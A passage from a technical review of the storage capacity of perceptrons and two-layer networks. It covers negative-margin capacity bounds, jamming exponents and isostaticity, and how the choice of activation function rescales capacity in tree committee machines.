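Capacity is reached after all of these transitions. According to Franz and colleagues, the whole capacity curve at negative margins lies where q(x) has a continuous part, so a finite number of replica-symmetry-breaking steps cannot give its exact position. The diagram is simpler in the unsatisfiable phase, where replica symmetry breaks along the vertical line κ = 0 at every load above 2. This line meets the de Almeida–Thouless line of the satisfiable phase at Cover's point.

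Annesi and colleagues found another boundary within the region of full breaking. At this boundary, the overlaps change from a continuous range to one with a gap, a difference that matters for algorithms that search for solutions.

### From Gardner's formula to tighter bounds

At κ = −0.5, Gardner's formula gives a capacity of 4.770. Michel Talagrand conjectured that the formula remains an upper bound at negative margins, and Stojnic proved this in 2013 using a comparison argument. The proof did not determine how far below the formula the true capacity lies.

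A refinement called *lifting* applies the same comparison to an exponential of the quantity being bounded. The exponent contains an adjustable constant c, and setting c = 0 recovers Gardner's formula. In *Fl RDT based ultimate lowering of the negative spherical perceptron capacity*, Stojnic (2023) finds that a nonzero c improves the bound only when κ is below about −0.622. Expanding the bound for small c gives the same threshold and shows that c helps when the variance of the squared shortfalls of a random weight vector is less than twice their mean. Montanari and colleagues describe their version of this bound as strictly better than Gardner's formula at all negative margins, but Stojnic's result contradicts this for margins between −0.622 and 0.

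Stojnic then develops lifting into a series of levels, each with more adjustable parameters. The first level is Gardner's formula, and the version that adjusts only c is a partial form of the second. The full second level has five coupled equations and the third has eight. Stojnic found closed-form relations between some of the parameters, which made the equations manageable to solve numerically.

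| Margin κ | Lower bound 1/Φ(κ) | Gardner's formula | Partial second level | Full second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.24 | 4.770 | 4.770 | 4.701 |
| −1 | 6.30 | 13.27 | 12.78 | 12.32 |
| −1.5 | 15.0 | 43.77 | 37.36 | 36.57 |
| −2 | 44.0 | 173.4 | 126.2 | 125.4 |

Gardner's formula gives a capacity 1.5 per cent above the full second-level result at κ = −0.5 and 38 per cent above it at κ = −2. The third level changes the results by about 0.1 per cent, so the series appears to converge quickly.

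The lower bound in the table comes from a simple algorithm that Montanari and colleagues analysed. It picks a random direction and finds the point in the solid ball that lies farthest in that direction while satisfying every inequality, which is a convex problem. If that point lies on the surface of the ball, it has full length and is therefore a solution. For large N this almost surely happens below load 1/Φ(κ), the load at which a random weight vector violates on average one pattern per weight. The proved bounds are still far apart, at 15.0 and 37.4 for κ = −1.5.

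### Locating the exact boundary

To find the capacity, Annesi and colleagues solved the equations for full replica symmetry breaking numerically. They approximated q(x) by a staircase with k steps, using k = 100 for two-layer networks and a similarly fine staircase for the perceptron. Starting from a guess for the staircase, they solved two coupled equations, one from the highest overlap to the lowest and the other in the opposite direction. They used the solutions to improve their guess and repeated the procedure until the staircase stopped changing. They then used a further formula to correct the range of x that the steps cover.

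This procedure works below capacity but becomes difficult at capacity itself, where the largest overlap reaches 1. Annesi and colleagues therefore extrapolated from lower loads, using a quantity they call the *reduced pressure*:

p = −(1/α) ∂s/∂κ.

The quantity p measures how fast the log-volume of solutions falls, per pattern, as the margin κ rises. Raising κ enlarges the obstacles in the particle picture, so p is analogous to the pressure of a gas, which also measures the response to a loss of space. Near capacity, p should grow in proportion to 1/(α_c − α) if s falls like the logarithm of α_c − α, as Gardner's expression does for κ ≥ 0.

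The inverse pressure 1/p then falls to zero along a straight line, and the load at which it reaches zero is the capacity. For example, if 1/p were 0.2 at load 4.5 and 0.1 at load 4.6, the capacity would be 4.7. Close to capacity, the computed points do fall on a straight line. At κ = −0.5, extrapolating that line gives a capacity of about 4.7, which agrees with the 4.701 that Stojnic obtained by a different method. Gardner's formula gives 4.770.

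Physicists call this result exact because it uses the full hierarchy of overlaps instead of cutting it off after one or two steps, but it has not been proved mathematically. Annesi and colleagues note that the scaling law for the pressure lacks a proof. Franz and colleagues derived how the equations behave near capacity, but they relied on a related assumption, taken from numerical work on spheres, that their scaling variable is proportional to the distance from capacity. The replica method also remains unproved for this problem. Montanari and colleagues point out that a standard technique for proving such formulas in magnetic models does not carry over to the perceptron.

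### Very negative margins

Rigorous results are sharpest in the limit of very negative margins. Montanari and colleagues proved that as κ tends to −∞,

α_c(κ) = (1 + o(1)) ln|κ|/Φ(κ),

where o(1) stands for a correction that tends to zero. Gardner's formula grows as κ²/(2Φ(κ)) instead. At κ = −10 this leading term is about 22 times larger than the correct one, and the ratio keeps increasing as the margin becomes more negative.

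A simple volume argument comes closer. The mean Gardner volume is (1 − Φ(κ))^P. If solutions disappear once this volume is exponentially small in N, the capacity should be a constant divided by Φ(κ), which is the correct growth except for a missing factor of ln|κ|.

The proof that solutions exist uses the *second moment method*. It takes a random quantity Z that is positive only when a solution exists, and compares the square of its mean with the mean of its square. If the ratio stays above a positive constant as N grows, so does the probability of a solution. The obvious choice for Z is the Gardner volume, but its ratio is exponentially small at every load. This is because satisfied patterns have positive outputs on average, since the margin cuts off the lowest ones. Solutions therefore tend to point towards the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its label, and the length of that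 sum varies from one set of patterns to another.

Montanari and colleagues removed this tendency by giving less weight to solutions with large outputs. Each pattern with signed output t contributes a factor e^(−ct), and they chose c so that the weighted average output is exactly zero:

c(1 − Φ(κ + c)) = φ(κ + c).

With this choice, pairs of almost perpendicular solutions dominate the mean of Z² up to a calculable load. A further argument then raises the probability of a solution to one. The upper bound uses the partial form of lifting. A proof for discrete weights would use the mean number of solutions, but the mean volume does not work here because a set of solutions can have a tiny volume without being empty. The two bounds have the same leading term, so they determine how the capacity grows.

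Capacity approaches its asymptotic formula slowly. At κ = −2.7, ln|κ|/Φ(κ) is about 286, while Stojnic obtains 943 at the full second level. The formula describes how capacity grows as κ → −∞, but estimates it poorly at the moderate margins that researchers can simulate.

### Crossing κ = 0

Gardner's formula is smooth at κ = 0, but it gives the true capacity only for κ ≥ 0. At negative margins, the capacity lies between the lower bound 1/Φ(κ) and Gardner's formula. Both equal 2 at κ = 0, so the capacity cannot jump there. Their slopes at that point are about −1.6 and −3.2, so lowering κ from 0 to −0.01 raises the capacity by roughly 0.016 to 0.032.

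The numerical values suggest that the true capacity curve stays close to Gardner's formula just below κ = 0. At κ = −0.3 the formula gives 3.311 and Stojnic obtains 3.298 at the full second level, a difference of 0.013. The difference is 0.07 at κ = −0.5 and 0.95 at κ = −1, so it shrinks faster than κ² as the margin approaches zero. If this continues down to κ = 0, the capacity curve has the same slope on both sides of zero. None of these works proves that the slopes match or establishes how many further derivatives agree.

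## What does a network look like exactly at the threshold?

At capacity, the *active* patterns hold the weights in place. Their signed output equals the margin, so their gap r is zero, while all other patterns have positive gaps. At positive margins, a jammed perceptron has fewer active patterns than weights, and the gaps of the other patterns do not cluster near zero. At negative margins, it has as many active patterns as weights, and the smallest positive gaps follow a power law that physicists had already found in packings of hard spheres.

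### Patterns at the margin

For κ ≥ 0, we can work out the distribution of gaps by leaving out one pattern and finding the last solution for all the others. That solution does not depend on the omitted pattern, so its signed output on that pattern is a standard normal variable. If the output exceeds κ, restoring the pattern changes nothing; otherwise, the weights have to shift, but only until the output reaches κ. In *Higher order corrections to the effective potential close to the jamming transition*, Altieri (2017) similarly splits each average gap into a part calculated without the pattern and a correction for its presence.

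The gaps therefore consist of a spike at zero and a tail. Counted per weight, the distribution that Franz and Parisi give is

g(r) = α_c(κ) [Φ(κ) δ(r) + φ(r + κ)] for r ≥ 0,

where δ(r) is a spike of total weight one at r = 0. The tail is an ordinary normal curve cut off at the margin, with a finite height at r = 0. The weight of the spike, α_c(κ)Φ(κ), is the number of active patterns per weight. For a perceptron with 1,000 weights at capacity, this gives:

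| Margin κ | Patterns | Active patterns | Share of patterns active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 961 | 665 | 69% |
| 1 | 520 | 437 | 84% |
| 2 | 200 | 196 | 98% |

A jammed state is *isostatic* if it has as many active constraints as adjustable parameters, and *hypostatic* if it has fewer. The perceptron is isostatic at κ = 0 and hypostatic at every positive margin, with 0.66 active patterns per weight at κ = 0.5 and 0.44 at κ = 1. The terms come from mechanics, where each sphere in an isostatic three-dimensional packing touches six others on average.

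Just above capacity, the active patterns become unsatisfied all at once. Franz and colleagues calculate that for κ ≥ 0 the lowest possible quadratic hinge loss per weight is

½(√(α/α_c) − 1)².

The loss rises smoothly from zero, but the share of patterns below the margin jumps from zero to Φ(κ) at the threshold. With κ = 0, 1,000 weights and 2,200 patterns, the total loss is only about 1.2, yet half of the patterns lie on the wrong side of the hyperplane, by about 0.04 on average. Minimising the quadratic loss produces many tiny shortfalls rather than a few large ones. Weights chosen to minimise the number of errors would misclassify fewer patterns.

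### Why the sign of the margin matters

For a positive margin, the best weight vector is the shortest one in a polytope. A balloon growing from the origin would first touch the polytope at this point. The point may be a corner, or it may lie in the middle of an edge or a flat side. The active patterns are the sides that meet there, so there can be fewer of them than weights.

For a negative margin, the best weight vector is the longest one. Kallus (2015), in *Scaling collapse at the jamming transition*, points out that a locally longest vector must end at a corner of the polytope. If w ended partway along an edge, it could move by a small step d or −d without leaving the polytope. At least one of these steps would lengthen w, because the squared length changes by ±2w·d + |d|². At least N sides meet at a corner, and when the patterns are random, no more than N pass through the same point.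 Exactly N sides therefore meet there, which makes the jammed state isostatic. This holds for every local maximum, so an algorithm that gets stuck at a poor solution also ends in an isostatic state.

The last pocket of solutions on the sphere has a matching shape. *Structure of solutions to continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (Kent-Dobias, 2025) describes the obstacles in the particle picture as having boundaries that are flat at κ = 0, bulge outwards when κ is negative and curve the other way when κ is positive. With three weights, the sphere is an ordinary globe. At a positive margin, the caps that two patterns permit can overlap in a lens that shrinks to a point, so two walls are enough to trap the particle. At a negative margin, a small pocket needs at least three walls, which form a triangle. With N weights, the last pocket almost always has N walls that all meet one another,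 like the faces of a tetrahedron.

The number of active patterns also determines how flat the loss is at the threshold. Each active pattern curves the quadratic hinge loss along one direction in weight space. At κ = 0.5, about a third of all directions therefore have no curvature. An isostatic perceptron has just enough active patterns to curve the loss in every direction, but Franz and colleagues note that the curvature is very small in many directions, which physicists call *soft modes*.

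### What a force means for a pattern

In a packing, particles in contact press on each other with a force. Similarly, in gradient descent on the perceptron's loss, each pattern below the margin pushes the weights along its input multiplied by its label, with a strength equal to its shortfall. Franz and colleagues call this shortfall the *contact force*. At a minimum of the loss, the pushes cancel, except for a component along w that could only change the length of w.

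As the perceptron approaches the threshold from the unsatisfiable side, all the shortfalls go to zero, but their ratios approach fixed values. Dividing each shortfall by the average shortfall gives forces that remain finite at jamming. Two patterns exactly at the margin can have very different forces. The force on a pattern is also the Lagrange multiplier of its constraint, which measures how much the best solution would improve if that constraint were relaxed slightly. A pattern with a force near zero barely restricts the weights.

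In an isostatic state, N forces must cancel in the N − 1 directions perpendicular to w, and this condition determines them up to a common factor. Simulations can therefore calculate the forces from the inputs of the active patterns, which is much more precise than measuring shortfalls that are nearly zero.

On the satisfiable side the loss is zero, so there are no shortfalls. Altieri defines the forces there as derivatives of an effective potential with respect to the gaps, where the potential accounts for the volume of solutions. Near jamming this potential depends on the logarithm of the average gap, so the force is inversely proportional to the gap and diverges as the gap closes.

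### Many small gaps, few small forces

At negative margins, Franz and Parisi find that small gaps and small forces at jamming follow power laws:

g(r) ∝ r^(−γ) with γ = 0.41269, and P(f) ∝ f^θ with θ = 0.42311.

The density of inactive patterns diverges towards the margin, while the density of active patterns falls to zero as the force becomes weak. Under these power laws, making a cutoff ten times smaller reduces the number of gaps below it by a factor of only about 4, and the number of forces by a factor of about 26. Both factors would be 10 if the densities were finite and nonzero at zero.

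Hard spheres in very high dimensions have the same two exponents at jamming as the perceptron. The agreement comes from the equations for full replica symmetry breaking. As the distance ε from jamming shrinks, the largest overlap q between solutions approaches 1, with 1 − q proportional to ε^k. The 2024 lecture notes *Statistical physics of complex systems* describe three scaling regimes near this point: patterns that become active, patterns that keep a positive gap, and a narrow range of gaps that joins the two.

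Franz and colleagues show that in the joining range, where gaps are comparable to √(1 − q), the equations contain neither the load nor the margin. They are identical to the equations for hard spheres. Solving them numerically gives k = 1.41574, and the other two exponents follow from it:

γ = (2 − k)/k and θ = (3k − 4)/(2 − k).

The exponents are therefore the same everywhere along the jamming line at negative margins. The distributions of large gaps and large forces still depend on the load, the margin and the model.

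### A relation from stability

Eliminating k from these formulas gives γ = 1/(2 + θ). Franz and Parisi explain this relation with a stability argument that Matthieu Wyart had developed for spheres. Take a jammed perceptron with a negative margin, whose weight vector is a locally longest one in its polytope. Choose the active pattern with the smallest force f, raise its output by s and keep the other N − 1 active patterns exactly at the margin. These N conditions determine how all N weights must move. The squared length of w changes by

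−fs + ANs²,

where A is a constant of order one. The first term is the cost of moving against the force. The second is the squared length of the shift itself, because each of the N weights changes by an amount of order s. The vector first becomes shorter, but once s exceeds f/(AN) it is longer than it was at the start. The jammed state is therefore stable only if another pattern reaches the margin first and blocks the move.

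The power laws determine whether a blocking pattern is close enough. When there are about N forces with density f^θ, the smallest is of order N^(−1/(1+θ)). The move must then stop before s reaches the order of N^(−(2+θ)/(1+θ)). The smallest gap, which determines when a new pattern becomes active, is of order N^(−1/(1−γ)). Requiring this gap to be small enough gives

γ ≥ 1/(2 + θ).

For N = 1,000 and the calculated exponents, ignoring constant factors, the smallest force is about 0.008. The limit on s and the smallest gap are then both about 0.000008, so the perceptron is only just stable. Stability alone gives an inequality, and showing that it becomes an equality takes further arguments. Franz and colleagues derived the equality analytically by matching two solutions of their equations in the unsatisfiable phase, one valid close to the threshold and the other deeper inside that phase.

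By the same argument, small gaps aren't necessary when the margin is positive. The best weight vector is then the shortest one, and opening a contact makes it longer at every s, so no blocking pattern is needed.

### Testing the exponents

To test the predictions, Franz and Parisi simulated perceptrons with 50 to 400 weights. They started from random weights at a margin too strict to satisfy and minimised the quadratic hinge loss. They then lowered the margin until the loss was about 10^(−12). The jammed states they reached are not the typical ones described by the replica calculation, but the distributions of small gaps and forces were compatible with the predicted power laws. The paper is inconsistent about the load, which is 3 in the text and 4 in the plot of the forces. The reported margin at jamming, −0.431, suggests that 4 is correct, since the best achievable margin is about −0.41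 at load 4 and about −0.24 at load 3. Franz and colleagues later extended the force measurements to 1,600 weights.

Kallus measured the exponents more precisely at load 4, with 200 to 2,400 weights and at least 20,000 random problems of each size. His algorithm repeatedly finds the point of the polytope that lies farthest in the direction of the current weight vector, which is a linear problem. Each step lengthens the vector until it reaches a local maximum. He then estimated the exponents from how quickly the smallest force and the smallest gap shrink as N grows:

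| | Small gaps, γ | Small forces, θ |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0.413 | 0.423 |
| Kallus's simulations | 0.404 ± 0.004 | 0.451 ± 0.006 |

The measured values satisfy the stability relation within their errors, but the force exponent differs from the predicted value by more than four times its stated error. Kallus suggests that the systems may still be too small, or that the theory applies only approximately to solutions found by such an algorithm. His values are close to the γ ≈ 0.38 and θ ≈ 0.44 that others had measured in three-dimensional packings of hard spheres.

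Finite size complicates these measurements because each distribution levels off at a constant below a cutoff, the scale of the smallest typical gap or force. Even with 2,400 weights, each power law is clean over at most a factor of 100. Researchers studying other packings had cited this levelling off as evidence against power laws. Kallus rescaled the distributions from different sizes and found that they fall on one curve, as expected if the cutoff moves towards zero as N grows. The shape below the cutoff depends on the algorithm. An algorithm that also jumps between corners to escape weak local maxima finds fewer very small forces, but the same power law above the cutoff.

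### Isostatic without power laws

Having as many active patterns as weights is not enough to produce the power laws. At κ = 0 the perceptron is isostatic, but Gardner's solution still gives a smooth tail of gaps. Franz and Parisi gave a broader counterexample, a random linear programme. They removed the constraint on the length of w, added a fixed random number to each pattern's output, and chose w to make the smallest resulting value as large as possible.

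Below load 2, a hyperplane almost surely puts every pattern on the correct side, so scaling up w raises the smallest value without limit. Above load 2, the smallest value has a finite maximum. This maximum lies at a corner, as the optimum of a linear programme generally does, and the jammed state is isostatic, meaning it has as many contacts as degrees of freedom. But the problem is convex at every load, so its solutions never break up into clusters. The calculated gap distribution is a spike plus part of a normal curve, with no divergence at zero. Simulations agreed with the calculations for both gaps and forces.

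The stability argument explains the difference. In a linear programme, opening a contact changes the objective in proportion to s, with no s² term that could make the move favourable at larger s. A weak force can therefore exist without a small gap to block the move. Franz and Parisi conclude that the power laws are tied to the fragmentation of the solution space, although they could not explain why the two occur together.

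### A loss that stays critical

The power laws in the gaps disappear well inside the perceptron's unsatisfiable phase with the quadratic hinge loss, but persist with a linear loss. Franz, Sclocchi and Urbani (2019) used the linear loss in *Critical jammed phase of the linear perceptron*, where each unsatisfied pattern contributes its shortfall to the loss instead of half the shortfall squared. This linear loss is the hinge loss used in support vector machines, a standard type of classifier.

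The linear loss has a kink at the margin. A pattern below the margin exerts a force of 1, however small its shortfall, and a pattern above it exerts a force of 0. A pattern exactly at the margin can exert any force in between, whichever balances the forces from the other patterns. Minima therefore tend to have many patterns exactly at the margin, even when many others are far below it.

Franz, Sclocchi and Urbani ran simulations with 1,024 weights and 5,120 patterns, replacing the kink with a smooth curve that they narrowed in stages. At a margin of about 0.22, the loss was about 1 per weight, far above zero. Most of the 200 problems they examined at this margin still ended with exactly 1,023 patterns at the kink. This is the isostatic number when κ is fixed, because the fixed length of w removes one of the 1,024 degrees of freedom.

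Both positive and negative gaps became more frequent towards zero, with an exponent of about 0.41. The forces became rarer near both ends of their range, 0 and 1, with an exponent of about 0.42. A pattern with a force near 0 is close to rising above the margin, and one with a force near 1 is close to falling below it. Franz, Sclocchi and Urbani showed that the equations near the two ends are mirror images of each other and match those at jamming.

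This behaviour occurs throughout the part of the unsatisfiable phase where replica symmetry breaks. With the linear loss, that region includes some positive margins. At a margin of about 0.76 and the same load, the loss had a single minimum, which was hypostatic and showed no power laws.

### Networks with a few hidden units

In a two-layer network, the output depends on several hidden units, so the perceptron's exponents may not apply. *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models* (Franz, Hwang and Urbani, 2018) tested three small architectures on random patterns. Each has K hidden units, and each unit reads its own N/K of the N inputs. Training adjusts the weights from the inputs to the hidden units, but the rule that combines the hidden units stays fixed. Hidden unit i first computes its *field* h_i, a weighted sum of its inputs.

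- The *parity machine* multiplies the fields together, so its output depends on whether the number of negative fields is odd or even.
- The *soft committee machine* passes each field through a smooth S-shaped function and adds up the results.
- The *ReLU machine* averages the amounts by which the fields exceed a threshold, counting fields below it as zero, and compares this average with the threshold.

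The numerical experiments used a decompression method borrowed from simulations of spheres. At a fixed load, they began with a margin so large that the network could not satisfy the patterns, and minimised the quadratic hinge loss. They then lowered the margin in steps until the loss reached zero. In the ReLU machine, the margin and the threshold are the same number, and all training patterns come from one class.

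During decompression they recorded the *pressure* p, the average shortfall, and the number of unsatisfied patterns per weight, z. In the isostatic networks, z approached 1 as the pressure vanished, with

z − 1 ∝ √p.

The excess of unsatisfied patterns over weights is proportional to the square root of the pressure. Soft spheres follow the same law, and Franz and colleagues derived it for the perceptron at negative margins. At load 3, all three architectures had exponents of about 0.42 for small forces and 0.41 for small gaps, as did perceptrons with correlated inputs.

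The parity and ReLU machines were isostatic at every load tested. The soft committee machine was hypostatic at low loads and became isostatic only above a load of about 1.75. A supplementary calculation with three hidden units gives a transition load of about 1.5, and finite-size effects make the transition less sharp in simulations. At load 2, just inside the isostatic range, the gaps did not quite follow the expected power law.

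### How several fields reduce to one

The K fields of a pattern are the coordinates of a point in K-dimensional space. The pattern satisfies the margin if this point lies in a permitted region. For a perceptron, K is 1 and the region's boundary is the single value κ. For a parity machine with two hidden units, the region has two parts, in opposite quadrants of the plane, where the fields have the same sign and a large enough product.

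Near jamming, the singular behaviour comes from patterns within a distance of order √(1 − q) of the boundary. At that scale a smooth boundary looks flat, and a point's state changes abruptly only when it crosses the boundary, which changes whether the pattern is satisfied. Franz, Hwang and Urbani show that the equations then separate into a regular part for the position along the boundary and a singular part for the distance from it. The singular part satisfies the same one-dimensional equations as the perceptron, so k, γ and θ are the same. A pattern's gap is proportional to its distance from the boundary when both are small, so the gaps have the same exponent as the distances.

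The ReLU machine's boundary has sharp corners, which never look flat, even up close. Patterns near a corner have different statistics, which depend on the corner's angle. But these patterns must be close in two directions at once, and their share vanishes too quickly to alter the exponents.

The shape of the permitted region also explains why the architectures differ in their number of active patterns. If replica symmetry holds, each pattern that would fall outside the region moves to the nearest point on its boundary. In the parity machine, some points are equally close to both permitted corners, so a tiny change can switch the corner a pattern moves to. Replica symmetry always fails before jamming when such points exist, and it also fails before jamming in the ReLU machine. In the soft committee machine, replica symmetry can hold up to jamming, as it does in the perceptron at positive margins,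 and the network is then hypostatic.

The numerical results are least certain for ReLU networks. With two hidden units and 240 inputs, z rises in two jumps of about one half each, as if each hidden unit jammed separately. The distance between the jumps shrinks as N grows, but Franz, Hwang and Urbani simulated fewer than 500 inputs and could not establish that it disappears.

They also considered labels generated by a second network of the same architecture, a "teacher", instead of random labels. In a parity machine with at least three hidden units, a state that has learned the teacher's rule exists above a certain load, but local training can remain in states that only memorise the examples. They expect those memorising states to jam with the same exponents if the states remain stable long enough, but did not simulate this case. Their networks also have fixed output weights, whereas deep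 networks in which training adjusts every layer show hypostatic jamming with apparently different exponents.

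## How many random patterns can a two-layer network store?

A two-layer network can store more random patterns per weight than a perceptron. The gain depends on the *activation*, the function that each hidden unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. If the units output only +1 or −1, the capacity per weight grows without limit as the hidden layer widens. Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are common in modern networks, output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. If each ReLU receives a separate share of the inputs, the capacity levels off at about 2.65 patterns per weight, compared with 2 for the perceptron.

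### The tree committee machine

The *tree committee machine* has the same layout as the small two-layer networks in the jamming experiments, with K hidden units that read separate groups of N/K inputs. Hidden unit i has a weight vector w_i of squared length N/K and a field h_i = (w_i·x_i)/√(N/K), where x_i is its group of inputs. The network applies the activation φ to every field, forms the sum

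f = [c₁φ(h₁) + … + c_Kφ(h_K)]/√K

and outputs the sign of f. A pattern with label y meets the margin if yf is at least κ. The output weights c_i are fixed at +1 or −1, so the load is still P/N. With φ(h) = h, it reduces to a perceptron. For activations such as ReLU that are positive on average, half of the output weights are +1 and half are −1, which keeps the average of f at zero.

In the original version, φ is the sign function and every c_i is +1, so the output is the majority vote of the hidden units. Physicists applied Gardner's method to this machine in the early 1990s. Assuming replica symmetry, they found a capacity of √(72K/π) for large K (Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina, 2019, *Properties of the geometry of solutions and capacity of multi-layer neural networks*). For 100 hidden units, that is 48 patterns per weight, which exceeds an upper bound by Graeme Mitchison and Richard Durbin.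 The same physicists noticed the contradiction and turned to one-step replica symmetry breaking, which lowered the prediction (Stojnic, 2024, *Exact capacity of the wide hidden layer treelike neural networks*). In 1995, Rémi Monasson and Riccardo Zecchina obtained (16/π)√ln K, or about 11 patterns per weight for 100 hidden units.

Cover's count rules out growth like √K. Each hidden unit is a perceptron with N/K weights, so it can label P = αN patterns in at most about (eαK)^(N/K) ways. The K units together can therefore produce at most about (eαK)^N combinations of labellings. Fitting typical random labels requires about 2^(αN) combinations, so α can't exceed log₂(eαK). For K = 100, this limits the capacity to about 11.6. The true capacity grows very slowly with K. Monasson and Zecchina's estimate rises only from 10.9 at K = 100 to 15.5 at K = 10,000.

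Baldassi and colleagues found that the capacity with ReLU units stays finite however many hidden units there are, although they had expected it to diverge here too. Their calculation, like later ones for other activations, relies on a close relation between wide two-layer networks and the perceptron.

### An effective overlap

Take two settings of the weights that have overlap q in every hidden unit, and give both the same random pattern. The two fields of each hidden unit are then standard normal numbers with correlation q. The hidden units read separate inputs, so f is a sum of K independent contributions. By the central limit theorem, the two values of f are jointly Gaussian when K is large, and their covariance is

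Δ(q) = Cov[φ(h), φ(h′)],

where h and h′ are standard normal with correlation q. The variance of each output is Δ(1) = Var φ(z), with z standard normal. Call this variance σ².

In the perceptron, the covariance of two outputs is simply q. Gardner's calculation depends on the patterns only through such covariances, so it carries over with the *effective overlap* Δ(q) in place of q and σ² in place of 1. The term for the rarity of weights with overlap q does not involve the patterns and stays the same. Under replica symmetry, the log-volume of solutions per weight is therefore

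s = min over q of { ½[ln(1−q) + q/(1−q)] + α ∫ Dt ln Φ(−u) }, with u = (κ + √Δ(q) t)/√(σ² − Δ(q)).

Annesi and colleagues show that the substitution also works with replica symmetry breaking, where each overlap in the hierarchy has its own effective overlap. They point out that Δ also appears in the theory of wide networks with random weights, where q measures the similarity of two inputs instead of two sets of weights.

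### The perceptron's curve, rescaled

At capacity q reaches 1, so only the behaviour of Δ(q) near q = 1 matters. Two fields with correlation q differ by an amount whose mean square is 2(1−q). When the difference is small, the activation multiplies it by its slope φ′(h). The mean square difference between φ(h) and φ(h′) is 2(σ² − Δ(q)), and therefore

σ² − Δ(q) ≈ (1−q) E[φ′(z)²].

For large positive u, ln Φ(−u) is close to −u²/2. The largest terms in the expression for s are then

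[1/(2(1−q))] × { 1 − (α/E[φ′(z)²]) ∫ from −κ/σ to ∞ of Dt (κ + σt)² }.

While the curly bracket is positive, the expression rises to plus infinity as q tends to 1, and its minimum lies at a smaller q. Once the bracket turns negative, the expression falls to minus infinity and no volume remains. The capacity is the load at which the bracket is zero. Taking σ² out of the integral leaves Gardner's integral at the margin κ/σ, which gives

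α_c(κ) = (E[φ′(z)²]/σ²) × α_G(κ/σ),

where α_G is the perceptron's capacity curve. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2020) derived this formula in *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks*. It stretches the perceptron's curve along both axes. The margin axis scales with σ, the typical size of the output. The load axis scales with E[φ′(z)²]/σ², which compares how strongly the weights can move the output with how widely the output spreads.

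A ReLU has slope 1 for half of all fields and slope 0 for the rest, so E[φ′(z)²] is ½. Its variance is ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, and the ratio is 1.467. At κ = 0 the capacity is therefore 2 × 1.467 = 2.934, or exactly 2π/(π−1). The error function, erf(x) = 2Φ(√2 x) − 1, is an S-shaped activation with mean squared slope 4/(√5π) and variance (2/π)arcsin(2/3). Its capacity at κ = 0 is 4/(√5 arcsin(2/3)), or 2.4514. (The main text of Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan's paper prints the variance in place of this expression, but gives the right number.)

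For ReLU at κ = 0.5, σ is 0.584, so the rescaled margin is 0.5/0.584 = 0.856. The perceptron's capacity at that margin is 0.613, and multiplying by 1.467 gives 0.90. The formula gives the following values at other margins:

| Margin κ | Perceptron | ReLU | erf | x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.93 | 2.45 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 3.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 1.47 |

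The ReLU network stores more patterns than the perceptron at margins below about 0.41 and fewer at larger margins. At large margins, the capacity is close to E[φ′(z)²]/κ², which for ReLU is half the perceptron's capacity. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan conclude that a nonlinear activation can raise the capacity while making classification less robust.

That conclusion depends on how we scale the margin. Multiplying a ReLU by 1/σ changes no classification at κ = 0, but it makes the network's capacity 1.467 times the perceptron's at every margin. We can also compare margins by how much input noise they tolerate. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per component moves a perceptron's output by about 0.1 and a ReLU network's by about 0.07, so a margin of 0.35 in the ReLU network gives the same protection as 0.5 in the perceptron. At those margins, the formula gives the ReLU network a capacity of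 about 1.23, still above the perceptron's 0.96.

### Which activations keep the capacity finite

At κ = 0, the replica-symmetric capacity of a nonlinear network is always above 2. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan show this by splitting φ into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts that are uncorrelated for a normally distributed input. A part of degree k adds its variance to σ² and k times its variance to E[φ′(z)²]. The ratio E[φ′(z)²]/σ² is therefore the average degree of the parts, weighted by variance. It equals 1 for a linear activation, 1.47 for ReLU and 2 for x².

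The *swish* activation, x/(1 + e^(−βx)), is nearly linear when β is close to zero, and the capacity is then near 2. As β grows, swish approaches a ReLU and the capacity rises to 2.934. With the usual choice β = 1, the capacity is 2.424.

The capacity stays finite in the limit of infinite width only if the activation φ has no jumps and both φ(z) and φ′(z) have a finite mean square. The sign function jumps at zero, so a small change in the weights flips some hidden units completely, and the share that flip is proportional to √(1−q) instead of 1−q. At an overlap of q = 0.99, σ² − Δ(q) is about 0.09 for threshold units and 0.01 for the perceptron. At q = 0.9999, it is about 0.009 and 0.0001. Two nearly identical settings of the weights can therefore give noticeably different outputs, and the replica-symmetric capacity is infinite.

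Steep but continuous activations lie between these cases. Replacing erf(x) with erf(10x) raises the replica-symmetric capacity from 2.45 to 13.6, but most of that increase disappears under one-step replica symmetry breaking. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan derived an upper bound on the one-step capacity that depends only on the replica-symmetric capacity and grows logarithmically with it. For erf(10x), the bound is about 4.9.

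The choice of activation also matters when nearly all input components are +1 and the labels are balanced. Only the few −1s distinguish one pattern from another, so the fields vary only slightly around zero, where erf and tanh are almost linear. The replica-symmetric capacity of a network with either activation therefore falls to 2, the perceptron's value. A ReLU has a kink at zero however small the fields are, so its capacity at κ = 0 remains 2.934.

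Neuroscientists use the tree committee machine to model a neuron whose dendrites each process their own inputs before the cell body combines the results. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan suggest that the sharp electrical spikes seen in dendrites could help with storage, because abrupt responses let the capacity grow with the number of branches. They do not test this idea experimentally in their paper.

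### Where the formula fails

Replica symmetry is exact for a perceptron with κ ≥ 0 because its solution space is convex. A nonlinear hidden layer removes this convexity at every margin. As the weights move in a straight line from one solution to another, the field of each hidden unit changes linearly, but the nonlinearity φ can make the output drop below the margin.

Annesi and colleagues calculated the load at which replica symmetry first becomes unstable and the capacity at three levels of approximation, all at κ = 0. They found the exact values by the same pressure extrapolation as for the negative-margin perceptron, and these values have not been proved mathematically either.

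| Activation | First instability | Replica-symmetric capacity | One-step capacity | Exact capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.721 | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| tanh | 1.753 | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| erf | 1.720 | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| swish | 1.806 | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |

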